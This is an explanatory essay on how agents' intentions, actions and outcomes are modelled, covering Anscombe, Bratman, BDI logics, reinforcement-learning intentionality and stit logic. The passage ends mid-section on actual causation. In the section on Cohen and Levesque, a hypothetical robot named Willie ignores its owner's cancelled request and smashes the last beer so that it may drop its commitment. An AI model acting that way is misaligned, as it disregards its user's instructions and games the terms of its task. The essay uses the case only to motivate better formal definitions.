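# Intention, action and outcome: how agents are modelled and when results can be attributed to what they intended

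## What does it mean to describe an agent by its intentions, actions and outcomes?

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Everyday speech uses the word much more broadly. People say that oxygen rusts iron, and they buy cleaning agents. As Alvarez and Hyman observe in *Agents and their Actions*, an agent in this loose sense is whatever makes things happen. Philosophers of action mostly use a narrower sense, in which an agent acts for ends. A flame is not an agent in this sense, because things merely happen in it.

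Such an agent is usually described by what it intends, what it does (the action), and what follows (the outcome), whether or not the agent meant it to. Saying that the outcome came about because the agent intended it is a further claim, called an attribution, which can determine whether a death counts as a murder or an accident. The three parts are harder to identify in a given case than they sound, since even the question of what the agent did has no single answer.

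### The man at the pump

The best-known example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone else has put a slow poison in the source, and nobody notices its effects until they are past cure. The people in the house are party chiefs who run a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner expects better men to take over once they are dead, and he has told the man at the pump all of this. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, his arm casts a shadow on a rockery that looks like a face from one spot, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe ends the passage by asking what this man is doing (reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page).

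A man pumping poisoned water into a household's cistern is moving his arm, pumping, filling the cistern, poisoning the household and making a clicking noise. Anscombe holds that these are several descriptions of one action. She also gives the example of a man who may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing Smith's plank is still the same action as sawing the plank. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Oedipus, who with one blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally. An action is therefore intentional under some descriptions and unintentional under others, so we can say whether it was intentional only once we have specified a description.

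Anscombe had a practical reason to care about how actions are described. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, because she held that he had murdered the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, one defence she had to answer was that Truman had killed nobody and had merely signed a piece of paper. If one action can have many true descriptions, "signing the paper" and "killing the civilians" can both describe what Truman did.

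Anscombe separates the intentional descriptions from the rest by asking the agent, "Why are you doing that?" The word "why" has several uses, which Speaks (2004) distinguishes in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*. It can be a request for evidence, as when someone who says that the cafeteria is serving french fries is asked "Why?" and answers that they saw it on a sign. It can be a request for a cause, as when someone asks why the lights went out and is told that a fuse blew. It can also be a request for a person's reason, as when someone asks why a man walked out of a lecture and is told that he needed more coffee. Anscombe proposes that an action is intentional when this last kind of "Why?" applies to it.

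As a definition this would be circular, since "reason for acting" is about as obscure as "intentional", and Anscombe admits as much. She therefore identifies the question by describing which answers show that it applies and which show that it does not. It does not apply if the agent answers "I was not aware I was doing that", or if the answer shows that the agent found out about the movement only by watching it. It applies if the answer gives a future aim ("to end the war") or a past wrong that calls for revenge. Perhaps surprisingly, it also applies if the answer is "For no particular reason", because the agent grants that a reason would have been appropriate and says that there was none.

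If we ask the man at the pump why he is moving his arm, and keep asking "Why?" of each answer, we learn that he is moving his arm to pump, pumping to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the people who drink from it. Each answer redescribes the same action and gives an intention with which he does what the previous description names. Anscombe holds that to understand the man's intention is to understand this order among the descriptions. The clicking is as real as the pumping, but it isn't part of the series because he does nothing in order to click.

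In a variant of the case, the man knows about the poison, and when asked why he is poisoning the household, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this answer falls outside the range that defines intentional action, though she then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that someone who keeps pumping for pay after learning of the poison does poison the household intentionally, although he does not intend their deaths. The two readings agree on the facts but differ over whether "intentionally" applies to side effects that an agent foresees but that are no part of his reason for acting.

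The test also has weaknesses. Anscombe ties it to the knowledge people have of what they are doing without observing themselves, and Speaks collects cases in which this knowledge and intentional action occur separately. A man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies at once may well be making them intentionally, yet he cannot tell whether he is succeeding until he looks. Someone who falls over from dizziness knows without looking that she is falling and why, but she is not falling intentionally. Anscombe seems to want to define intentional action by this self-knowledge, while Speaks suggests that a theory of intentional action should explain the connection between them. That seems right, and the "Why?" question remains a good way to find the descriptions that matter in an ordinary case even if it doesn't define intentional action.

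### Three uses of "intention"

The example of the hired pumper shows that doing something intentionally can differ from intending it. This is one instance of a more general difference between uses of the word "intention", and Anscombe opens her book by distinguishing three of them.

- Intention for the future: the evening before, the man says "I'm going to pump tomorrow."
- Acting intentionally: he is pumping, and not by accident or in his sleep.
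- The intention with which he acts: he is pumping in order to kill the household.

Each of these can occur without at least one of the others. A person may intend to write a book review, which is intention for the future, without having done anything about it yet. A person may also doodle intentionally with no further purpose. Still, nobody thinks "intention" is ambiguous in the way "bank" is, and philosophers have looked for what connects these uses. Most now start from intending as a state of mind and explain the other two in terms of it. They include the planning theorists, who stress how intentions organise later conduct. Some followers of Anscombe instead hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little has happened yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a man who has taken a wrong turn can still intend to walk home by the shortest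 route, though it is hard to say that he is on the way to doing so.

Attribution depends mainly on the intention with which someone acts, because this sense of "intention" refers to what the action was for. The word "intention" on its own is best kept for this sense.

### The standard conception of agency

Anscombe and the American philosopher Donald Davidson established what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception, which consists of two claims. The first is that intentional action is more basic than action, meaning that an event is an action only because it is intentional under some description. The second is that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason.

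In Davidson's example, a person comes home and flips a switch to turn on the light, which alerts a burglar the person didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar is still the person's action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". If a sleeper's arm had knocked the switch, the event would not have been intentional under any description, so it would not have been an action. Alvin Goldman instead treated alerting the burglar as a second action, generated by turning on the light. On his view too, the unintended action depends on an intended one.

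The standard theory adds to this conception the claim that an action is intentional because the right mental states cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* recounts Davidson's argument for including causes, using the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut, but he also wants a bottle of cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but suppose that he went for the haircut. Davidson saw no way to explain the difference between the reason Larry acted on and the one he merely had, except that the first caused him to go. One can accept the standard conception and reject this argument. Anscombe did not think that the relation between an intention and an action was causal in this way.

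Some philosophers deny that agency needs intentions. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, count a bacterium as an agent because it is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with them to keep itself in existence. It does this without any mental picture of a goal. Others point to human skill, such as jazz improvisation or driving a familiar road, where conscious planning seems to play little part. A defender of the standard conception can answer that a skilled driver is still going somewhere and uses the skill to carry out longer-term intentions. The better reply to the bacterium example is to concede that the standard conception describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. Barandiaran's account is stricter than the standard conception in one respect, because it requires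 a metabolism, and on that ground its proponents deny even minimal agency to artificial systems.

### The description as a causal model

The burglar case shows why actions and outcomes are hard to keep apart. What a person does can be redescribed in terms of its consequences: because the burglar takes fright, the person has frightened a burglar. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." Formal work draws a similar line by stipulation, letting one variable stand for the action and treating whatever depends on that variable as a possible outcome.

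*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses causal models to describe an agent's intentions, actions and outcomes. A causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables are background factors, whose values come from outside the model. Each of the others has an equation that specifies how it depends on other variables. One of these is the action variable, whose possible values are the things the agent could do. No variable can depend on itself, either directly or through other variables. An assignment of values to the background factors, which may be called a setting, therefore determines all the other values, which can be found by solving the equations in order.

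The pump needs four variables besides the background. Let U be 1 if the man sets himself to pump and P be 1 if the source is poisoned; these are the background factors. Then:

```
A = U        he pumps
C = A        the pump clicks
W = A        water from the source reaches the cistern
D = W × P    the household dies
```

When U = 1 and P = 1, every variable equals 1, so he pumps, the pump clicks, the water arrives and the household dies.

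An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its equation. If a neighbour shuts a valve between the pump and the cistern, we replace W = A with W = 0 and leave the other equations unchanged. A and C are still 1, because U is still 1, but D is now 0 × 1 = 0, and the household lives. Someone who instead learns that no water has arrived, with the original equations in force, can infer that the man is not pumping and the pump is silent. Shutting the valve doesn't support that inference, because it affects only W and the variables that depend on it. Muffling the pump (C = 0) would save nobody, since clicking and dying go together only because pumping causes both.

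What the equations leave out is what the man wants. C = A and W = A have exactly the same form, so as far as they go, clicking and filling the cistern are on a par. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a utility, a number expressing how much the agent prefers each complete way that things might turn out, and probabilities for what the agent is unsure of before acting. The expected utility of an action is then an average over settings, with each setting weighted by its probability:

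```
EU(a) = sum over settings s of
        Pr(s) × utility of what results in s when A is set to a
```

Suppose the man thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the source is poisoned. If he is part of the plot, his utility might be 10 for the deaths minus 1 for the effort of pumping. Pumping then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and staying at home has 0. If he is the hired man, indifferent to the deaths, his utility might be 3 for a full cistern, which earns him his wage, minus the same 1 for effort. Pumping then has an expected utility of 3 − 1 = 2, and staying at home again has 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent maximises expected utility, so the man pumps in both cases, and the household is equally likely to die.

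The utilities therefore partly serve the purpose that the answers to "Why?" served for Anscombe. But no term in the model stands for an intention, so a definition has to construct one from the equations, probabilities and utilities. The modeller's choice of variables also matters a great deal, for much the same reason that the choice of description mattered in the pump example. If the modeller leaves out C, we cannot use the model to ask whether the man meant to click.

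Attributing an outcome to an intention requires a link from intention to action and another from action to outcome. In the pump model, the equation A = U represents the first link, rather crudely, and the equations for W and D represent the second, from pumping to death. The first link fails in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a man intends to skip breakfast but skips it because he forgot about it. He gets the result he intended, but his intention did not lead him to act. The second link may fail in the pump case if the man does exactly what he set out to do but nobody dies because the valve is shut or the source is clean. Even when both links hold and the intended outcome occurs, it may come about in such a freakish way that it is an accident.

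## What does an intention add to beliefs and desires?

The pump model has probabilities for what the man believes and utilities for what he wants, but no term for what he intends. According to the belief-desire theory, it doesn't need one, because intending to pump is just wanting the results of pumping more than those of any other option, and believing that one will pump. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes most philosophical theories as reducing intentions to beliefs and desires in this or a similar way.

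The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued against reducing intentions to beliefs and desires in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treats intentions as partial plans that an agent has committed to. Suppose that on Monday a woman with a bad tooth decides to have it filled on Thursday at ten. She already wanted the tooth fixed and believed that a filling would fix it, but the decision changes how she reasons from then on. She stops weighing the filling against living with the ache, because she has settled that question. She now has to work out how to get to the clinic and who will look after her children. She turns down a meeting for Thursday at ten, even one she would enjoy, because she can't attend both. If her car breaks down, she looks for a bus.

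A desire does none of this by itself. She can want to be at the clinic and also want to be at the meeting without being irrational, but she can't rationally intend both while knowing they clash. Even her strongest desire leaves her free to keep deliberating.

Bratman is concerned with agents who can't recalculate everything at every moment, and who need to know on Monday what they will do on Thursday so that they and other people can plan around it. A defender of the belief-desire theory may reply that Monday's decision adds nothing, because the patient can compare her options afresh on Thursday and will go if the filling still comes out best. That might be true of an agent with unlimited time to think. Ties are also a problem for reducing intentions to beliefs and desires. If two dentists are equally good and equally near, the patient's beliefs and desires rank them equally. Once she has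 picked one, she has reason to find out the way to that clinic but not to the other, although she wants neither dentist more than before.

Another reduction uses belief alone. The computer scientist James Allen identified the intention to do something with the belief that one will carry out a plan that includes it. Singh, in the chapter *Intentions*, objects that someone can believe he will do something without being committed to trying again if the first attempt fails. People also have many beliefs about what will happen, including about events they intend to prevent. And a person may intend something without being sure he can do it.

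This last point follows Bratman, who holds that intentions must be consistent with beliefs but need not include a belief in success. The woman can't rationally intend to have the filling on Thursday while believing that she won't have it, but she can intend it while wondering whether the dentist will be on strike. In lecture slides on practical reasoning, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) hold the slightly stronger view that an agent who intends something believes that under normal circumstances she will succeed.

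### Choice with commitment

Bratman's account leaves open exactly when an agent may give up an intention. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) tried to state these conditions in logic, both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action.

Their example is a household robot called Willie, whose owner asks for a beer. Willie agrees but never brings it, explaining later that it intended to but decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed, but when the owner next asks for a beer and then says never mind, Willie brings it anyway. After more repairs, the manufacturer promises that Willie will drop a commitment only when it has fulfilled it or can't fulfil it. The owner sends Willie for the last beer in the house. Willie picks up the bottle, smashes it and rolls away, because bringing the beer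 is now impossible and the robot can therefore drop its commitment.

To explain what is wrong with each version, Cohen and Levesque build intention out of two attitudes, belief and goal. They use possible worlds, each of which is one complete, unbranching course of events from past to future. The agent doesn't know everything, so many worlds are compatible with what she believes. From these she selects the ones she would choose to have come about.

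```
BEL(p)   = p is true in every world the agent thinks possible
GOAL(p)  = p is true in every world the agent has chosen
```

The chosen worlds must be among those she thinks possible. Cohen and Levesque call this requirement realism, and it prevents her from having goals she believes are unattainable. It also makes "goal" a very broad notion. Anything she believes holds in every world she thinks possible, so it holds in every world she has chosen and counts as one of her goals. If she believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, the sunrise is one of her goals in this sense. These goals are the "choice" in the paper's title.

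The commitment comes from adding a rule about time. An agent has a persistent goal that p if all of these hold:

```
PGOAL(p) =   BEL(p is false now)
         and GOAL(p is true later)
         and she does not drop that goal before
             she believes p is true
             or believes p will never be true
```

An intention to do an action is then a persistent goal of a particular kind:

```
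INTEND(a) = PGOAL(she has done a, having believed
                  just beforehand that she was about to do a)
```

The clause about belief is there because a persistent goal could be achieved by accident. Someone with the persistent goal of having unlocked a door might lean on the handle without noticing and unlock it. She would have achieved her goal, but not by doing what she intended.

Willie's first failure breaks the rule about dropping goals, because the robot gave up the beer without believing either that it had brought the beer or that it never could. The second failure shows that the rule is too strict. Cohen and Levesque therefore let a persistent goal depend on a reason, such as the owner's wanting a beer, and also let the agent drop the goal if she comes to believe that the reason no longer holds. Their theory rules out smashing the bottle too, even though an agent may drop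 a goal that she believes impossible. As long as Willie has the goal, the beer arrives in every world it has chosen. Willie believes that no beer arrives if it smashes the bottle, so it smashes the bottle in none of those worlds. It therefore can't choose to smash the bottle while it has the goal, and it has no grounds for dropping the goal first.

### The filling and the pain

Suppose the woman is certain that the filling will hurt. She intends the filling, but she doesn't seem to intend the pain. Wooldridge and colleagues call this the side effect or "package deal" problem. It affects any logic in which an agent's attitudes follow from her beliefs, and the definitions above can show where it arises.

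In every world she thinks possible, having the filling causes pain. The worlds she has chosen are among these, and she has the filling in all of them. She is therefore in pain in all of them, so the pain is one of her goals in the thin sense. So far, the logic gives the answer we wanted to avoid.

Cohen and Levesque use persistence to explain why a patient who wants a filling, and expects it to hurt, does not intend the pain. An agent drops a persistent goal only when she believes that it has been achieved or that it never will be. Suppose a friend tells the patient about a good anaesthetic. She now thinks a painless filling is possible and chooses worlds in which she has one. She still has the goal of having the filling but has dropped the goal of being in pain, although she believes neither that the pain has come nor that it never will. The pain was therefore never a persistent goal, so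 she never intended it.

It is less clear that the definition works if the friend never calls. Suppose the woman believes until Thursday that fillings hurt, has the filling, and feels the pain. She had no occasion to drop the goal of being in pain before she believed the pain had come, so she never did. The rule about dropping goals concerns what the agent actually does, so she has complied with it, and pain was a persistent goal. The extra clause in the definition of intention excludes the sunrise, which she does nothing to bring about, but it doesn't obviously exclude the pain, since she goes to the clinic knowing that what she is about to do will hurt.

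The definition thus makes her intention on Monday depend on whether a friend happens to ring on Tuesday, which can't be right. A defender could rewrite the rule to cover what she would do if she learned of an anaesthetic, whether or not she does. That seems to be the idea behind the example. But the rule then describes a disposition, and the logic needs a way to compare what the agent does with what she would have done.

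Bratman's functional roles also imply, without a formal definition, that the patient doesn't intend the pain of her filling. She doesn't look for ways to make sure the filling hurts, refuse painkillers because they clash with her plan, or go back on Friday for the pain if the filling turns out painless. Bratman's own example is a bomber who intends to destroy a munitions plant and believes that the school next to it will blow up as well. He doesn't intend to blow up the school, though how far he is answerable for the children is a further question. According to Singh's chapter, Bratman adds that intending such expected effects would be irrational, since they would only distract the agent from what he is after.

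Means are different from side effects. If the woman believes that she must travel to the clinic to have the filling, Bratman holds that rationality requires her to intend to travel there. But her beliefs about travelling and about pain both have the form "if I have the filling, this happens too". The rule therefore needs to represent what contributes to what. A rule based only on the "if" can't distinguish a means from a side effect, for the same reason that the equations for the pump couldn't distinguish filling the cistern from clicking.

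### Intention as a third attitude

Rao and Georgeff gave up defining intention in terms of belief and goal, and their logic treats it as an attitude on the same footing as the other two. They also changed the structure of the worlds, making each one a tree with one past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. Several trees represent the agent's uncertainty about which world she is in, while several branches in one tree represent the choices open to her. In a conventional decision tree, the arcs leaving a chance node would correspond to different worlds, and those leaving a decision node to different branches in one world.

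The agent has one set of trees for her beliefs, another for her goals and a third for her intentions. Each branch of a tree is a possible future. For each tree she thinks possible, there must be a goal tree that keeps only some of its branches, the futures she wants. For each goal tree, there must be an intention tree that keeps only some of those branches, the futures she commits herself to.

The converse does not have to hold, so she may have goal trees that match nothing she believes possible. One of them can contain a filling without pain. Something is a goal only if it is true in all the goal trees, so pain is not a goal, however firmly and permanently she believes that fillings hurt. The same reasoning applies to intention. Rao and Georgeff therefore avoid the difficulty about the friend who never calls. They also avoid giving her goals such as the earth's being round, which she has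 under Cohen and Levesque's realism.

This solves the problem, but the woman avoids intending the pain only by aiming partly at a world that she is certain does not exist. The logic also merely permits her not to intend the pain. It equally permits her to intend the filling without intending to travel to the clinic, even if she is certain that she must, because none of Rao and Georgeff's eight basic axioms requires an agent to intend the necessary means. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their agent still intends every logical truth, and that if she intends one thing, she intends whatever follows from it by logic alone.

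Singh would accept closure of this kind when designing artificial agents. In his example, having an operation is assumed to entail spending a day in hospital, and a person intends the operation but doesn't intend the day in hospital. An outside observer who describes a system by its possible actions can't separate the two, because every course of action that leads to the operation also leads to the day in hospital. Singh grants that this is a shortcoming for anyone who wants to clarify what people mean by intention.

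Rao and Georgeff's logic also separates trying from succeeding. It has different formulas for a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries. Under one axiom, an agent who intends a basic action, meaning one she can perform directly, will do it. Whether she succeeds depends on the environment. This distinction is helpful for attribution, but the axiom guarantees only that the action accompanies the intention, not that she acts because of the intention.

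### Three kinds of commitment

Because intention is a separate attitude, Rao and Georgeff can vary the conditions under which an agent gives it up. They define blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment.

| Commitment | She keeps the intention until | If she learns that no clinic can treat her | If she stops caring about the tooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | she believes that she has had the filling | She keeps it | She keeps it |
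| Single-minded | she believes that she has had it, or no longer believes that she can | She may drop it | She keeps it |
| Open-minded | she believes that she has had it, or no longer has it as a goal | She may drop it, since a goal must be something she believes she can achieve | She may drop it |

An agent can also mix these. Rao and Georgeff find one mixture particularly interesting, in which the agent is open-minded about her ends and single-minded about her means. She can change her ends, but once she has chosen the means to an end, she doesn't reconsider them.

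They use these definitions to prove results about success. Another of their axioms, which resembles one of Cohen and Levesque's, requires the agent to give up every intention eventually, so she cannot put things off for ever. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when she believes she has achieved it, so she will eventually believe she has achieved whatever she intends. If her beliefs are also always true, she will achieve it.

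In *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*, Singh objects that proofs of this type make the agent succeed by fiat. The proof has no premise about whether a clinic exists, whether the woman knows how to reach it or whether she sets out. We assumed that she will drop the intention and that she won't drop it before succeeding, and together these assumptions imply that she succeeds. Singh's example is a cash machine that intends to pay a customer but can't because its rollers have jammed. He wants a specification to distinguish what the machine intends from what it can do, so he adds a separate notion of know-how. A proof of success should then take as premises that the agent intends the outcome, knows how to bring it about and acts on the intention.

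The objection seems correct, and Rao and Georgeff partly anticipate it. They note that their first results hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They then prove that a single-minded agent will also come to believe she has succeeded if she performs only actions she intends and keeps her beliefs about the outcome after each one. This brings action into the proof, but it suits a world without surprises like Singh's jammed rollers.

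Singh also doubts that logic alone can determine how long an agent should keep an intention, since that depends on the advantages and disadvantages of the available actions and on the effort of reconsidering them. An agent that never reconsiders will act on intentions that are no longer useful, while one that reconsiders constantly loses what Bratman thought intentions were for. Singh concludes that persistence should be a constraint on how an agent revises its intentions, not part of the meaning of "intention".

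### The agent loop

Programmers built systems on this pattern before the logics were complete. According to *Planning Agents*, the first implemented architecture with beliefs, desires and intentions was PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. Bratman himself, with David Israel and Martha Pollack, proposed another, IRMA, in 1988. Computer scientists call such designs BDI architectures, after the initials of the three attitudes. They differ in detail, but most run some version of this loop:

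```
repeat:
    observe the world and revise beliefs
    deliberate: adopt intentions that fit the beliefs
                and the intentions already adopted
    plan: find means to what is intended
    act: carry out the next step
    drop any intention that the commitment
         strategy allows the agent to drop
```

Each of Bratman's roles has a place in this loop. The agent deliberates only over options that its existing intentions leave open, its intentions give the planner its problems, and the last step determines how long each intention persists. A system of this sort has a practical answer to the package deal problem, because anyone examining it can look at its list of intentions. The patient's pain is not on the list, since it never enters the loop as something to plan for. But the list shows what the program treats as an intention, so how informative it is depends on how the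 program uses it.

A recent definition puts more into each entry on that list. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, has in mind personal assistants that run all day and must judge for themselves when to act. He defines an intention as a commitment with five parts:

```
i = (target, priority, persistence condition,
     termination condition, permitted behaviours)
```

Suppose such an assistant has a standing commitment to help its user meet her obligations. It hears her agree to a colleague's request for a revised report by Friday. Nobody has instructed the assistant to do anything, but the conversation makes its dormant commitment relevant. The assistant notes the deadline, sees from her calendar that Friday is full, reserves time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It sends nothing, because it isn't permitted to send messages without her confirmation, and it waits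 for a pause in the conversation before mentioning any of this.

In Rao and Georgeff's scheme, a commitment strategy is a property of the agent, whereas in Ferreira's each intention has its own conditions for persisting and ending. An assistant could hold firmly to a medical appointment but readily drop a restaurant booking. Ferreira also separates being committed from being ready to act, which the earlier logics do not. The agent computes how strongly each commitment bears on the present situation, and a commitment can lead to behaviour only when this readiness exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the risk of acting and with how disruptive it would be to interrupt someone. If several commitments exceed it, the agent selects one by priority. It then chooses among the behaviours permitted for that intention, which always include waiting and doing nothing.

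The last part of Ferreira's definition, a limit on the means, has no counterpart in Cohen and Levesque's, whose agent is committed to an outcome and may use any means she knows of. Ferreira's definition avoids the side effect problem because whatever isn't in the target isn't intended, but this relies on someone having already written the target down. The definition doesn't help find the target of an agent that has none written down. Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical, so it remains unknown whether systems built this way would judge such moments well.

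### Does intention need planning?

All of these accounts describe agents that think ahead. Singh thinks a theory of intention shouldn't assume that agents do this, because some systems respond directly to their surroundings without storing or interpreting plans. On his account, an agent intends whatever comes about in every future it prefers, and its preferred futures depend on the strategy it is following. We can describe a strategy without supposing that the agent represents it.

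Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, go further and attribute intentions to systems that can't predict anything. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. Some programs learn or are given a model of the world, which they use to predict the result of each action. Model-free programs have no such model and learn only by trial and error. After training, the policy no longer changes, and the program looks up an action for the situation it is in. Ashton and Franklin compare this with the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, as opposed to the slow, effortful thinking of System 2. They warn that psychologists dispute whether people have two such systems.

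Their argument uses a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff (1990). An agent does something with the intention of bringing about an outcome if:

- she wants the outcome;
- she believes that what she does might bring it about;
- she acts because of that belief.

Planning isn't one of these conditions. Suppose a robot in a corridor can turn left or right, and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches its charger. In training, turning left leads to the charger nine times in ten, and turning right two times in ten. The robot's stored estimates of the reward settle near 0.9 for left and 0.2 for right, and it learns to turn left. Ashton and Franklin would say it wants to reach the charger, because it is rewarded for doing so. It turns left because doing so brought it to the charger more often, and they suggest that this also satisfies the conditions about belief.

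The step from the training history to a belief is the weakest in the argument, and Ashton and Franklin say that they may be "stretching belief too far". A belief has to be about something. The figure 0.9 is an estimate of reward and contains no information about its source. If reaching the charger also switched on a lamp, the robot would store the same number, and nothing in the robot would make it a belief about the charger rather than the lamp. Beliefs also normally change with evidence. If someone moves the charger to the right after training, the robot will keep turning left because its policy is fixed.

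Human habits, such as driving the usual road to work, give the argument less support than they first appear to. Davidson accepted that people can act intentionally without deliberating first, and Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that habitual actions can be intentional. Schlosser requires, however, that the agent either had a conscious intention that started the action or consciously formed a relevant one at some time in the past. The driver once decided to take this job and learned this route, but the robot has no such decision in its past.

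Ashton and Franklin conclude, more cautiously, that a model-free program may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it. They compare it to a person in one of Herbert Simon's examples who has solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but can explain the solution only with the puzzle in front of her. The training environment contains the facts about chargers and lamps that the policy leaves out. Including it makes the attribution more defensible, but also changes what we are attributing. The robot has its policy because turning left causes it to reach the charger, whereas Duff's conditions require the agent to believe that this causal link exists.

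One could drop the condition about belief instead. Ashton and Franklin mention a definition from experimental psychology on which an agent intended an outcome if its attitude towards the outcome caused it. They also mention a definition by Ashton, which requires that the outcome was the agent's goal, that the agent could have acted otherwise and that its action foreseeably caused the outcome. A trained program meets these definitions more easily, since "foreseeably" need not mean that the program itself foresaw anything. They can be useful to a court or regulator that wants to know what a system was for, but they describe something closer to the purpose of a designed thing than to the state of mind that Duff describes.

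How much planning an intention needs depends on which sense of the word is meant. When the robot turns left to reach the charger, it is at most acting with an intention. It has nothing like the woman's intention on Monday to have a filling on Thursday, because nothing in it settles a question in advance or excludes a conflicting option. Ashton and Franklin note that one can't tell a model-free program not to intend something. Engineers can rule out certain actions by adding a "shield", a separate component that blocks those actions before the program can take them. The shield often has a model of the world, which it needs to check restrictions that extend over time.

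## When is an outcome the agent's doing, and when is it luck?

When the robot in the corridor turns left, it reaches its charger nine times in ten. Whatever we decide about its intentions, we can ask whether the robot brought about a particular arrival or got there by luck. Logicians answer this by asking what the agent's choice guaranteed. Researchers who use causal models ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently while certain other facts stayed the same. Neither method refers to intentions. Philosophers have found cases in which an agent intends an outcome and the intention causes it, but the outcome is still an accident, so attribution needs more than an intention that causes the intended outcome.

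### Seeing to it that

In 1988 the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the sentence form "the agent sees to it that ...", or "stit" for short. Any sentence can fill the gap. *Stit and the language of agency* (Perloff, 1991) contrasts this approach with that of Davidson, who treated actions as events. *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap, 1991) gives one reason for preferring sentences: "propositions and sentences have negations, but actions and events do not." For example, we can negate "Jones butters the toast" and then say that Jones sees to it that he doesn't butter the toast, which is roughly what refraining is.

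The idea goes back at least to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something so or making it not so. Brian Chellas gave the first explicit semantics in 1969, in which an agent sees to something if it is true in every world under the agent's control. Belnap complains that neither Chellas nor his immediate successors made clear what it means for a world to be under someone's control. He finds a more intuitive picture in Lennart Åqvist's work from the 1970s, which used trees like those game theorists draw.

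*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) sets out the version that became standard. A tree consists of moments, each with one past and possibly several futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's options divide the histories passing through that moment into groups. By choosing, the agent selects a group, but other agents and chance determine which history in the group comes about. Suppose that Suzy has a rock and is looking at a bottle:

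```
                        +-- h1  the rock hits, the bottle breaks
           Suzy throws -+
          /             +-- h2  a gust takes the rock, the bottle survives
moment m +
          \
           Suzy holds ----- h3  the bottle survives
```

The definitions are then:

```
Suzy guarantees p       =  p is true on every history in
                           the group she actually chooses
p is settled            =  p is true on every history through m
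Suzy sees to it that p  =  she guarantees p, and p is not settled
```

Logicians call the guarantee condition alone "Chellas stit". *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) explains that adding the condition that p is not settled gives "deliberative stit". Without that second condition, Suzy would count as seeing to it that the bottle either breaks or survives, which is true whatever she does.

If Suzy holds on to her rock, she sees to it that the bottle survives, because holding guarantees this and the bottle breaks on h1. If she throws and the bottle breaks, as she intended, she does not see to it that it breaks, because her throw was also compatible with h2 and so did not guarantee the result. For the same reason, the robot never sees to it that it reaches the charger, even on the nine occasions when it does. The definition excludes luck, but it also excludes most of what people do with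 rocks, rifles and cars, since even a 99 per cent chance of success is not a guarantee. We could leave h2 out of the tree because such gusts are rare, but then we would be deciding for ourselves how much luck to ignore.

The logic deals better with several agents. It assumes that agents choose independently, so any combination of their simultaneous choices is possible. Suppose Suzy and her friend Billy both have perfect aim and choose at the same moment whether to throw. If both throw, each throw guarantees that the bottle breaks. This wasn't settled before they chose, because both could have held back. Each of them therefore sees to it that the bottle breaks.

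Suppose instead that Billy waits, and will certainly throw if Suzy doesn't. The bottle then breaks on every history, so in stit logic Suzy doesn't see to it that the bottle breaks, even when she throws and her rock smashes it. If Billy might lose his nerve, there is a history on which neither throws, so Suzy does see to it that the bottle breaks when she throws. Whether stit logic counts the breaking as Suzy's doing therefore depends on how reliable Billy is, even though he did nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect stit logic to have trouble with standard examples about causation because it lacks counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different.

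A defender of stit could describe the outcome more finely. Suzy can see to it that the bottle is broken by her rock, because that wasn't settled. But the word "by" then expresses the causal relation we were hoping to define. *Action Theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) classifies stit among the theories that identify an action with its outcome, rather than those that also describe the means. When two routes lead to the same outcome, we need some account of the means to say which route the agent took.

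### Actual cause

The plain counterfactual test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This fails when Billy is waiting in the wings, as we can see from a causal model:

```
ST = 1                         Suzy throws
BT = 1 − ST                    Billy throws exactly if Suzy doesn't
BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1,    the bottle shatters
     otherwise 0
```

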